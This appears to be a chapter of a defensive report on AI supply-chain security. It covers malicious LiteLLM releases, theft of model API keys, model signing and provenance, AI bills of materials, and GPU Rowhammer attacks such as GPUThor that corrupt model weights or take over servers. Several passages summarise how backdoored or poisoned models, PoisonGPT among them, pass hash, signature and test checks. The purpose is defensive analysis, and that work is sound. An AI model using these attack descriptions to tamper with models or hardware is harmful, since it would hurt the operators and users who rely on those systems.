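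Version pinning by users is the only measure in the table that works in both cases without depending on LiteLLM's staff. It has to cover transitive packages and Docker images too. Pinning the image to the label "latest" would not protect users, because that label moved to the malicious image. A short waiting period before each update would have avoided both malicious releases.

Since mid-November, LiteLLM's pipeline has signed each release with a temporary key instead of storing a permanent one. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but it would not have stopped the October release, because the attackers didn't need to take the key out of the pipeline. The company has also promised to cancel every token connected with its internal systems, which addresses what went wrong more directly.

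### Other poisoned AI packages

In May 2026 TeamPCP used another AI package in this way, publishing a malicious version of the Python package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* of 12 May notes that Mistral had never released a version with that number. The package was one of more than 170 that the group poisoned in the same campaign, most of them for JavaScript. LiteLLM depends on Mistral's service to connect to Mistral's models, but it was unaffected because it sends requests with a general web library and never installs Mistral's package.

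Ultralytics, whose software identifies objects in images, had a similar problem in December 2024. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that two malicious versions on PyPI installed a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The company removed them and released a fixed version. As at Aqua, removing the first malicious release did not end the attack. Within days, users reported two more malicious versions with higher version numbers, so anyone who had followed the usual advice to install the newest version could have been infected again.

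An attacker can also exploit the installer without stealing credentials, so protecting publishing credentials does not prevent this attack. PyTorch's experimental nightly builds used to depend on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Python's installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, so for several days, people who installed a nightly build on Linux got malware that collected files and system information. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

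### Why AI gateways attract thieves

A gateway stores the keys for every AI provider an organisation uses, so one theft can give access to several accounts. The October malware searched the gateway's database for these keys, and LiteLLM concluded that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys for the hosted models behind the gateway.

The March attack looks less deliberately aimed at AI. Trend Micro argues that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI and that LiteLLM was caught up in it. The order of events supports this, since the group first attacked security tools that many kinds of company use. The Mozilla.ai article, however, describes LiteLLM as chosen for the keys it holds. Both accounts may be partly right, since the attackers could have stolen credentials from many projects through Trivy and then picked LiteLLM as one of the most valuable.

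Stolen model access is easy to sell. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's security researchers describe an illegal service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One supplier to the service made more than 500,000 requests with a victim's keys in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. A company that relied on its monthly bill to detect the theft would have found out too late to prevent the loss.

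Usage alerts can help, but one group of thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger them. A spending limit works even if nobody sees an alert, as long as the AI provider enforces it. If only the gateway enforces it, a thief with the provider's key can bypass it by sending requests directly to the provider. The insurer could give its gateway a separate key for each provider, with a low daily limit and no access to other cloud services. But a rush of claims after a storm might reach that limit, so staff need a quick way to raise it.

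Thieves can also attack a gateway directly, without a malicious release. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes two vulnerabilities that the security company Check Point found. One let any user, even one with read-only access, take control of the gateway. The other let a user redirect requests to an outside server and capture the provider's keys. If the insurer's claims handlers had gateway accounts, one handler's stolen password might have been enough to exploit these flaws. LiteLLM fixed both, but the fixes protected only customers who updated.

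LiteLLM now worries that publishing a fix will help attackers, because AI agents can quickly work out from it how to exploit the flaw. It has set up a private registry that will deliver fixes for the most severe flaws before their public announcement, so that organisations with access can update before attackers can study the fix. Until the announcement, everyone else stays vulnerable and gets no warning to restrict the gateway or switch it off.

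## What signatures, provenance records and bills of materials prove

The signature on LiteLLM's malicious October release was accurate, because the file had come from LiteLLM's own pipeline. A hash is evidence that nobody has changed a component, a signature that a particular party released it, and a provenance record that its maker built it in a stated way. People easily confuse these claims with each other and with the claim that the component is safe, which none of the three shows. A bill of materials lists a system's components so that the operator can look them up when something goes wrong.

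### Four claims about a file

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives an unrelated number. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷, attempts to make a malicious file with the same hash as a given good one. If two hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. But the insurer also needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash. If it copies the hash from the page that offers the file, anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

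A developer signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the key's owner wanted to sign them, or that the file is current. A compromised hub could serve an old version with a flaw that the developer has since fixed, and the old signature would still be valid.

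A provenance record states which inputs went into a file and what process produced it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, ends every such claim with "as attested by identity A". The qualifier matters because cryptography can prove that A made the statement but not that the statement is true. If a claim turns out to be false, the coalition suggests trusting A less in future, which doesn't help a customer who has already relied on the claim.

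Developers can also sign claims about safety, such as a score on a security test. The signature stops anyone from altering the score undetected, but a backdoored model with a well-chosen trigger would still pass the test. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness. But it wrongly adds that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", when the signature on a model that does harm is good evidence of who released it.

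### How to sign and check a model

A model usually consists of several files, and a separate signature for each would be awkward to check. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of them with one signature. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. The developer's signing program does the following:

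1. It computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can hash a very large file in portions.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file and leaves the model as it was.

To check the model, the insurer's program first verifies the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares them with the list. The model passes only if

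Verify(K, M, s) = true, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i,

where K is the signer's public key, M the manifest and s the signature. H is the hash function, fᵢ is a file on the insurer's disk, and hᵢ is the hash that the manifest gives for it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends repeating the check just before loading the model, because someone could alter the files after the download. For the same reason it wants developers to sign as soon as training ends. If they sign only at publication, an insider could change the weights in between and the signature would cover the changed version.

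A private key that a company keeps for years may leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses short-lived keys instead. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that account. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the checker then verifies the certificate and confirms that a public log contains a record of the signing. Nobody can quietly remove entries from this log, so developers can watch it for signatures they didn't make, as Sigstore's documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises.

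People are most likely to make a mistake when deciding whose signature to expect. In 2023, researchers demonstrated the PoisonGPT attack by uploading an altered model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, since the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to the attacker. This is true if the user already knows who should have signed the model. If the user copies the signer's name from the fake page, the check will pass, and the signature may be traceable only to a throwaway account. The account that added malicious chat templates to its own models in November could have signed the models again after changing them.

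### A malicious release with a valid signature

Attackers first broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2019. In 2020 they put malware on the server that built its network-monitoring product, Orion. When a build started, the malware swapped one source file for a malicious version and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the compromised software with its real certificate and sent it to thousands of customers. The attackers didn't need the signing key because the company signed the software for them, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the attack as an example of a leaked key.

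A customer who checked the file's hash and signature would have found both valid, because the file was exactly what SolarWinds had released. Provenance is another possible check. Its best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed using for AI models because a signature leaves many questions about them unanswered. SLSA's first build level requires only that a provenance record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of each project's build steps, so that the project cannot forge its own record.

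An ordinary provenance record for Orion would have shown the right source code and server, because the attackers swapped the code on that server after it had been fetched. Provenance works better against an attacker who makes the pipeline fetch code from the wrong place, provided the record lists every source and someone checks the list against the expected sources.

An independent rebuild from the clean source on another machine would have shown that the Orion release had been tampered with, because the hashes would have differed. This check requires a reproducible build process, which is designed to give identical results every time.

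### Why rebuilding a trained model is so hard

This check is mostly unavailable for a large model, partly because rounding differs from run to run and partly because the training examples can depend on timing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Some machines generate the attempts while others update the weights, and a machine may receive new weights halfway through an attempt. The timing of the machines and the network therefore determines which version of the model wrote which line. A rerun would produce different attempts, so the model would learn from different examples. To reproduce the original run, the developer would have to fix the order of the arithmetic and also record or control the timing of the whole cluster. An outsider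 would also need the training data and a similar cluster.

Some later steps are easier to repeat. If a publisher states that it merged two models in given proportions, or converted one to lower precision with a particular program, the insurer can usually do the same on one machine and compare the results. The comparison would expose a backdoor added during the merge or conversion, but not one that was already in a parent model.

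Even a perfect rebuild of a trained model would not reveal poisoned data. If the training set contains 250 malicious documents, repeating the training without tampering produces a model with the same backdoor and the same hash.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" (SBOM stands for software bill of materials). These elements add to an ordinary SBOM and fall into seven clusters.

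| Cluster | Elements | What it records | A possible entry for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with what tool, and how the parts are related | Security team, 3 December, version 1.4 |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's producer, version, components, data flows and intended use | Letters pass through the gateway to one of two models |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training methods and limitations | The base model and the adapter, each with its hash |
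| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity, licence and hash | Old claims letters, some with medical details |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list if one exists | GPU driver version; no hardware list from the cloud company |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and where to find known flaws | Filter on incoming letters; link to the developer's advisories |
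| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Result of a manipulation test; uptime |

The group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help show how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. The omission is unfortunate because an assistant that drafts letters and one that pays claims could have nearly identical lists, and a reader would have to work out the difference from the descriptions of data flow and use.

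The document also has no separate element for a model's base model, which appears as an example under "Model description", alongside the model's capabilities and limitations. The metadata can record that one component derives from another, but the document's examples of this are ordinary software. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, propose 21 data fields, with lineage as a separate field for both models and datasets. They also object that the document's entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way, and that elements that are "not mandatory" can hardly be a minimum.

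CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner organisations, covers software in general. Of its 17 data fields, eight describe each component, nine describe the list itself, and none is specific to AI. It is stricter than the G7 document about gaps. Whoever writes the list must include transitive dependencies and state whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

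The general list fits models poorly, partly because it may leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include weights. It also defines a dependency as a component that another needs to operate. By that definition, the insurer's adapter depends on its base model, but a fully retrained model doesn't depend on the original, because it runs without the original file even though it may have inherited a fault from it. Operators of AI systems therefore need both lists.

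### Looking up an advisory

Suppose the insurer now has four AI systems and keeps this inventory.

| System | Gateway version | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant | 1.82.6 | Model A |
| Call summariser | 1.84.0 | Model A |
| Policy search | None | Model B, derived from Model A |
| Fraud screening, bought from a vendor | Unknown | Withheld |

An advisory reports a flaw in gateway versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. An engineer who searches the inventory can see at once that the claims assistant uses an affected version, that the call summariser and policy search do not, and that someone must ask the vendor about fraud screening. Without the inventory, the engineer would have to inspect each system, and might not think of the one the insurer bought.

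A month later, researchers find a backdoor in Model A, and the insurer searches its records for systems that use it. The claims assistant and the call summariser match directly. The policy search tool appears only if the query traces Model B back to Model A. The vendor withheld the identity of its system's base model, so the insurer has to ask again. A query that treated "withheld" as "no" would have missed that system.

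The insurer could also go wrong by trusting a blank result too much. CISA expects the recipient of a list to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the component isn't there. It leaves methods for checking that a list is complete out of scope. Suppose a fraction b of systems contain a certain package, and lists record it in a fraction c of the systems that do. If a list doesn't mention the package, the chance that the system contains it anyway is

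b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + 1 − b).

If a bill of materials has a 90% chance of listing any package a system contains, an unlisted package that is found in 2% of systems has only a 0.2% chance of being present. For a package found in 60% of systems, the chance is 13%. A missing entry is therefore the weakest evidence of absence for the most common packages, which are also attractive targets.

Even a complete list of parts doesn't show the insurer whether the claims assistant ever runs the flawed code, though a supplier can publish a notice, in a format called VEX, stating whether a flaw affects its product. The list also cannot show whether a thief has already used the flaw, or how a model will answer a particular letter. Friedman and Leiserson add that agents may start up, connect to outside tools and disappear within one task, so the list cannot show what such a system is doing at a given moment.

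### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program on their own computer and seeing the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the requests. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again, so the discovery depended on an oversight. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model.

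Cursor confirmed the connection and called the omission a mistake. It names Kimi K2.5 as the base in its technical report. Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, said it was part of an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. So this was a failure of disclosure, and nobody has shown that Composer 2 was unsafe or that Cursor stole anything.

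A hash or a signature would not have revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. If Cursor had signed Composer 2, the signature would have been valid and correctly named Cursor. Cursor's training could change every weight, so the new files would not match the hash of any Kimi file. Customers couldn't compare the weights another way, because Cursor runs the model itself. An honest provenance record would have listed Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor could have written one. Under the G7 elements, Cursor could have named the base model in a free-text description, where a search for "Kimi K2.5" would miss "kimi-k2p5".

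The base model can still matter after extensive further training, because planted behaviour can survive it. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), in The Indian Express, reports a Cursor vice president's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. That share doesn't show how much of the base's behaviour remains. A company that learned of a fault in Kimi K2.5 would want to test for it in both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which was released in May and started from the same Kimi checkpoint. If Cursor had included an entry reading "base model: withheld", customers would at least have known to ask about the base.

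### How common these records are

The published evidence on adoption consists mostly of announcements. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model NVIDIA has published in its own catalogue since March 2025 has an OpenSSF signature. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. These announcements do not show what share of public models are signed or how many users check the signatures. It is quite possible that few users do, because the common usage patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in public code included no check of a model's origin.

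Bills of materials for AI are at a similar stage. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell tools for making them, that at least two open-source projects exist, and that more than one major contractor claims to keep such lists internally. They don't say how many AI systems have a list or how complete the lists are.

Judging by current model documentation, most lists would probably have gaps. Earlier measurements suggest that publishers state the parentage of at most about 40% of models on Hugging Face. At that rate, if each publisher decides independently, the chance of an unbroken record over five generations is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The true figure may be higher because careful publishers probably build on each other's work, but many lists would still end in "unknown".

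### Should governments require them?

The main arguments for requiring a bill of materials are speed and incentives. An operator with a good list can respond to an advisory in minutes, and a supplier who has to disclose its parts has a reason to choose them well. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a buyer can easily check whether a list exists and has the right form. If the product's contents later turn out to differ from the list, the buyer may have a claim for breach of contract.

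The strongest argument against requiring bills of materials now is that nobody has agreed what they must contain. Suppliers would have to fill in a different form for each customer, and customers would receive lists that their tools couldn't compare. Many of the largest AI developers also treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so those entries would be blank for the most widely used models. Some companies worry that a bill of materials would show attackers what to target, though access controls can limit who sees it.

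Friedman's support for software bills of materials is no surprise, since he led the US government's work on them for years, but the memo takes these objections seriously. It would first require suppliers to keep an inventory and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for third-party software. Meanwhile, a working group would agree on the contents of a shared list. The memo's model law allows 540 days for this and another 180 to write the list into contracts, almost two years in all.

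This seems about right for training data and full lineage, where the definitions are unsettled, but it is too slow for the basics. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. A buyer could ask today for each model's name, version and immediate base, with "withheld" as a permitted answer. The insurer could include that question in its next contract without waiting for a law.

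### If the cryptography has to change

All signatures depend on mathematical problems that attackers are assumed to be unable to solve. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. US agencies also see no "immediate and widespread threat" yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

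The public therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures on models. The instructions for Sigstore's tool use a common type of elliptic-curve key, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace anyway. If someone broke those signatures, they could sign a malicious model in any developer's name. A forger gains nothing from collecting signatures today, unlike a thief who stores encrypted messages to read later. But after a break, people checking older models might not be able to tell an old signature from a new forgery. Developers can avoid this by signing their models again with a post-quantum algorithm before a break happens.

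Switching to post-quantum signatures should be easier for models than for most uses of cryptography. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size matters for a website that makes thousands of connections a second, but not for a model file of many gigabytes.

The replacement, ML-DSA, may not last forever either. In separate research, Anthropic found a new theoretical attack on the kind of problem behind it. The attack works only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and Anthropic still rates the standard among the strongest available. But ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics. Signing tools should therefore make it easy to change algorithms more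 than once. The insurer can also keep its own offline record of the hash of every model it has approved, which would remain useful after a signature algorithm failed, as long as the hash function remained secure.

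## Security flaws in AI chips and servers

A matching hash shows only that the insurer's base model is intact on disk. Flaws in chips, drivers and server firmware can still let an attacker change the model while it runs in a GPU's memory, or take over the whole server. The flaws that researchers have published so far are mostly ordinary engineering weaknesses, with no sign that anyone planted them.

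### The layers under a model

While a model runs, its weights sit in the GPU's memory. The driver, which has full control of the server's operating system, determines which parts of that memory each program can use. Container software keeps applications apart so that several can share a machine. Network cards and switches carry data between servers, and some cards have their own processor and software. The management controller is a separate computer that lets administrators replace firmware, restart the server, or reinstall its operating system.

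| Layer | What an attacker gains | Who can fix a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Altered weights, other users' data, sometimes the whole server | Nobody, in memory chips already sold; whoever runs the server can switch on protections |
| Driver | Control of the operating system, starting from an ordinary program | Nvidia writes the fix; the cloud company installs it, or a tenant that manages its own operating system |
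| Container software | A way out of one container into the host and its other containers | Nvidia writes the fix; whoever runs the host installs it |
| Network cards and switches | Traffic between servers, and a route to more of them | The maker writes the fix; the data centre's operator installs it |
| Management controller | Control that can survive a reinstalled operating system | The firmware's supplier, then the server's maker, then the data centre's operator |

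### How reading memory can change it

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak a little faster. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer. The usual limits on which memory a program may write to don't prevent this, because the program never accesses the row whose bits it changes.

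Researchers have studied Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Memory makers responded with a defence that spots heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on discrete graphics cards. The University of Toronto team tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bit flips across four memory banks (sections of the memory) after testing each for about 30 hours. The most sensitive bit flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row within one refresh period of 23 milliseconds.

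Eight flips were enough to ruin a model because of how computers store weights. In the common 16-bit format, a weight normally has the value

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024),

where s is the sign, e is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. If the highest bit of e flips from 0 to 1, e rises by 16 and the weight becomes 65,536 times as large, so 0.02 turns into about 1,311. Two of the four flips that the team tried on models hit this bit. They cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit m, changed a weight by about 6% at most, and had almost no effect.

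The figures are for the worst of 50 placements of each flip, though eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy. The attack required the attacker and victim to share a GPU, and a memory manager that passes freed memory straight to the next program. All five models were older image classifiers, and the team found no suitable flip for 32-bit weights. A claims assistant damaged this way would probably write nonsense, which the handlers would notice at once. The attack is therefore better suited to sabotage than to quietly changing which claims get paid.

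### From damaged models to control of the server

Attacks published in 2026 did more harm by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. One wrong bit there can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used such a flip to read and change all of the host computer's main memory, in about a minute on average. They also tested far more hardware than the Toronto team had. Of 17 RTX A6000 cards, 16 had flips, while none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards did. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, so a test of one card is weak evidence about another of the same model.

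*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also attacks page tables. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000. Both attacks work only if the server's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

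The next attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked even with the IOMMU switched on. A GPU must still be able to write to a few areas of memory that it shares with its driver, and the driver relied on the data there. By corrupting that data, the researchers gained full control of the operating system. They also read secret keys and a language model's weights from the GPU's memory. In another test, they changed a single instruction in one of Nvidia's mathematics libraries, which reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to zero. Checking the model's weights would not have revealed the tampering, because the weights had not changed.

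All these attacks assumed error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the memory system can repair small errors. On an RTX A6000, it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud companies that left ECC off by default. In July 2025, Nvidia advised customers to switch it on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported.

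### What error correction stops

That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to flip far more bits. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026 and published in August, ahead of the ACM CCS security conference in November. The paper gives flip rates for all five attacks.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
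|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not relevant | A ruined model |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Control of the server |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Control of the server |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Control of the server |
| GPUThor | 114,488 (measured with ECC off) | On | Off for most flips, on for one | Control of the server |

GPUThor also produced 72,768 flips per gigabyte on an RTX A4000, 75,024 on an A4500 and 377,552 on an A5000. Its headline claim of 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks is based on comparing the A5000 with the A6000 cards used in those attacks. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor still produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer.

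More flips defeat ECC because they start to land close together. These cards appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and to detect two. With three, the hardware can mistake the pattern for a single error somewhere else, "repair" the wrong bit and report success. If n flips fall at random among B blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

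n² / 2B.

One bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, and GPUThor caused an average of 14,311 flips per bank. The formula predicts 12 double flips per bank, and GPUThor found 13. At GDDRHammer's rate of 95 flips per bank, an attacker would expect one double flip in nearly 2,000 banks, so ECC looked sufficient until attacks could flip more bits. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so GPUThor's 150 times as many flips produced over 20,000 times as many double flips.

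With ECC on, the team's A6000 had 94 detected but uncorrectable errors across four banks, and one error that ECC failed to detect. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If errors come every t hours and recovery takes r hours, the card is unavailable for a fraction

r / (t + r)

of the time. At roughly one error an hour and 18 minutes to recover, that is about 23%. The team estimates one error every 20 minutes on the A5000, which would raise it to 47%.

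An attacker can also take over the server. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds, which is long enough for the attacker to use the corrupted page table if the IOMMU is off. The one undetected error didn't stop the GPU, and the team used it with the driver weaknesses from GPUBreach to take control even with the IOMMU on. Nvidia could perhaps close that route by fixing the driver, but it cannot repair the memory.

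The GPUThor team showed that its attack gives full control of an A6000 with error correction (ECC) on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for all four cards, but the team couldn't test the other three with ECC on because the cloud company that rented them out didn't allow it. ECC still makes an attack much harder. On the A6000, a takeover took about a minute without ECC and about four days of preparation with it.

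According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for researchers, Nvidia's August 2026 notice recommends that operators switch on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

These attacks need only an ordinary program with access to the GPU, so they are possible even if the insurer rents whole machines and shares its GPUs with no other customer. A malicious package in the claims assistant would have that access, and could use Rowhammer to take control of the server.

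### Which data-centre chips have not flipped

None of these papers reports a flip in the chips that train and run the largest models. GPUHammer found none on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory, HBM. GPUThor found none on the A10, A30, L4 or L40, all sold for data centres, after testing one gigabyte on each. The A10 belongs to the same chip family as the vulnerable cards, so chip family alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable.

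The GPUThor paper has no results for the H100 or for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Their memory chips have built-in error correction, which can repair single bit flips and hide them from testers. According to GPUBreach, Nvidia's security notice suggests that both generations may be affected. The A6000 also seemed almost immune when the best attack found only eight bit flips, so a failed attack on an A100 is limited reassurance. The risk today is greatest for companies that, like the insurer, run models small enough to fit on cheaper workstation cards.

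### Drivers and containers

Attackers can often exploit a driver through a software flaw alone. Nvidia's May 2026 bulletin included a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, in which the driver kept using memory it had already freed. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a supplier asks whether it has to patch Dell servers it maintains for a financial company. The servers are on a closed network, and only someone who can already run a program on the machine can exploit the flaw. Dell had told the supplier to ask Nvidia, but the supplier had no support contract with Nvidia.

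A closed network makes the flaw less urgent, but the driver still needs a patch. New models and packages have to enter the network, and any of them could contain the program the attacker needs. The exchange also shows that a fix can exist while nobody feels responsible for installing it. The insurer could avoid this by writing into its cloud contract who updates the driver and how soon.

Containers are a weaker barrier than they may appear because all the containers on a machine share one operating system. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU, and part of it runs with full privileges on the host. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in that part, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container take over the host. On a shared AI service, one customer could have used it to reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia released a fix,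 which each host's operator had to install.

Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable copy of the toolkit. Most of those probably ran only their owners' containers, so the danger was mainly to companies that run other people's containers. An earlier container-escape flaw in the same toolkit, which Wiz reported in 2024, needed a second fix because the first was incomplete. When customers share a machine, a separate virtual machine for each one is a stronger barrier than a container.

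### Network equipment and management controllers

In August 2026 Nvidia fixed several flaws in the software that runs its network switches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes one in how a switch processes the messages that neighbouring devices send to announce themselves. A malformed message could let an attacker run code on the switch. These messages normally travel only between directly connected devices, so the attacker would first need to control a machine connected to the switch, such as a server. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists the affected versions, but the list helps only people who know which version their switches run. The insurer can find out only by asking the cloud company.

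Network cards can have their own management controllers. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a bulletin about a serious flaw in the controller on its BlueField cards. It also published a critical bulletin that month covering 11 flaws in its DGX H100 and A100 servers.

The best-documented case is a flaw in MegaRAC, the management-controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and it received the maximum severity rating of 10. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could bypass its login and then install malicious firmware or make the server unusable. The affected models included an HPE server built for eight GPUs. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but did not describe the attacks. It was the first management-controller flaw on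 the list.

AMI had corrected its own code before the disclosure, but each server maker then had to build and test an update for its own machines, and each data centre had to install it. Delay at any stage leaves the server exposed. Security programs on the server's operating system may not detect an attack on the controller, because it runs beneath them. The Australian-led guide recommends keeping the controllers on a separate network that only administrators can reach, which helps even before a fix is available.

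### Chips that compute wrong results

A server can also produce wrong results without any attacker. Manufacturing defects and wear can make a chip miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't catch these errors, because it protects stored data and they occur during the calculation. A chip might multiply correctly for months and then start failing, but only on certain numbers at high temperature.

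Published rates of silent corruption measure different things. Google engineers reported in 2021 a few faulty CPU cores per several thousand machines. Researchers studying Alibaba's data centres found in 2023 that 3.61 in every 10,000 CPUs caused silent corruption. For accelerators, Google wrote in its 2023 report on the Gemini models that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

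Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that a training run on 16,384 H100 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, six of which it traced to silent data corruption. That is roughly one incident for every 400 years of a single GPU's operation. At that rate, an insurer with eight GPUs would have one incident in about 50 years, while a lab with 100,000 would have one about every day and a half. The real rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only the errors that someone noticed.

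These averages can mislead a small operator. Incidents tend to come from a few bad chips, so most small operators would never have an incident, but one with a bad chip could have them every week.

### Telling an attack from a fault

An attack on GPU memory can look like normal wear. Nvidia's cards replace a damaged row of memory with a spare after each uncorrectable error. When a bank runs out of spares, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement. GPUThor brought an A6000 to this point within 18 hours. An operator who followed the normal procedure would send the card back, losing the evidence of the attack, and install a new card that the attacker could target again.

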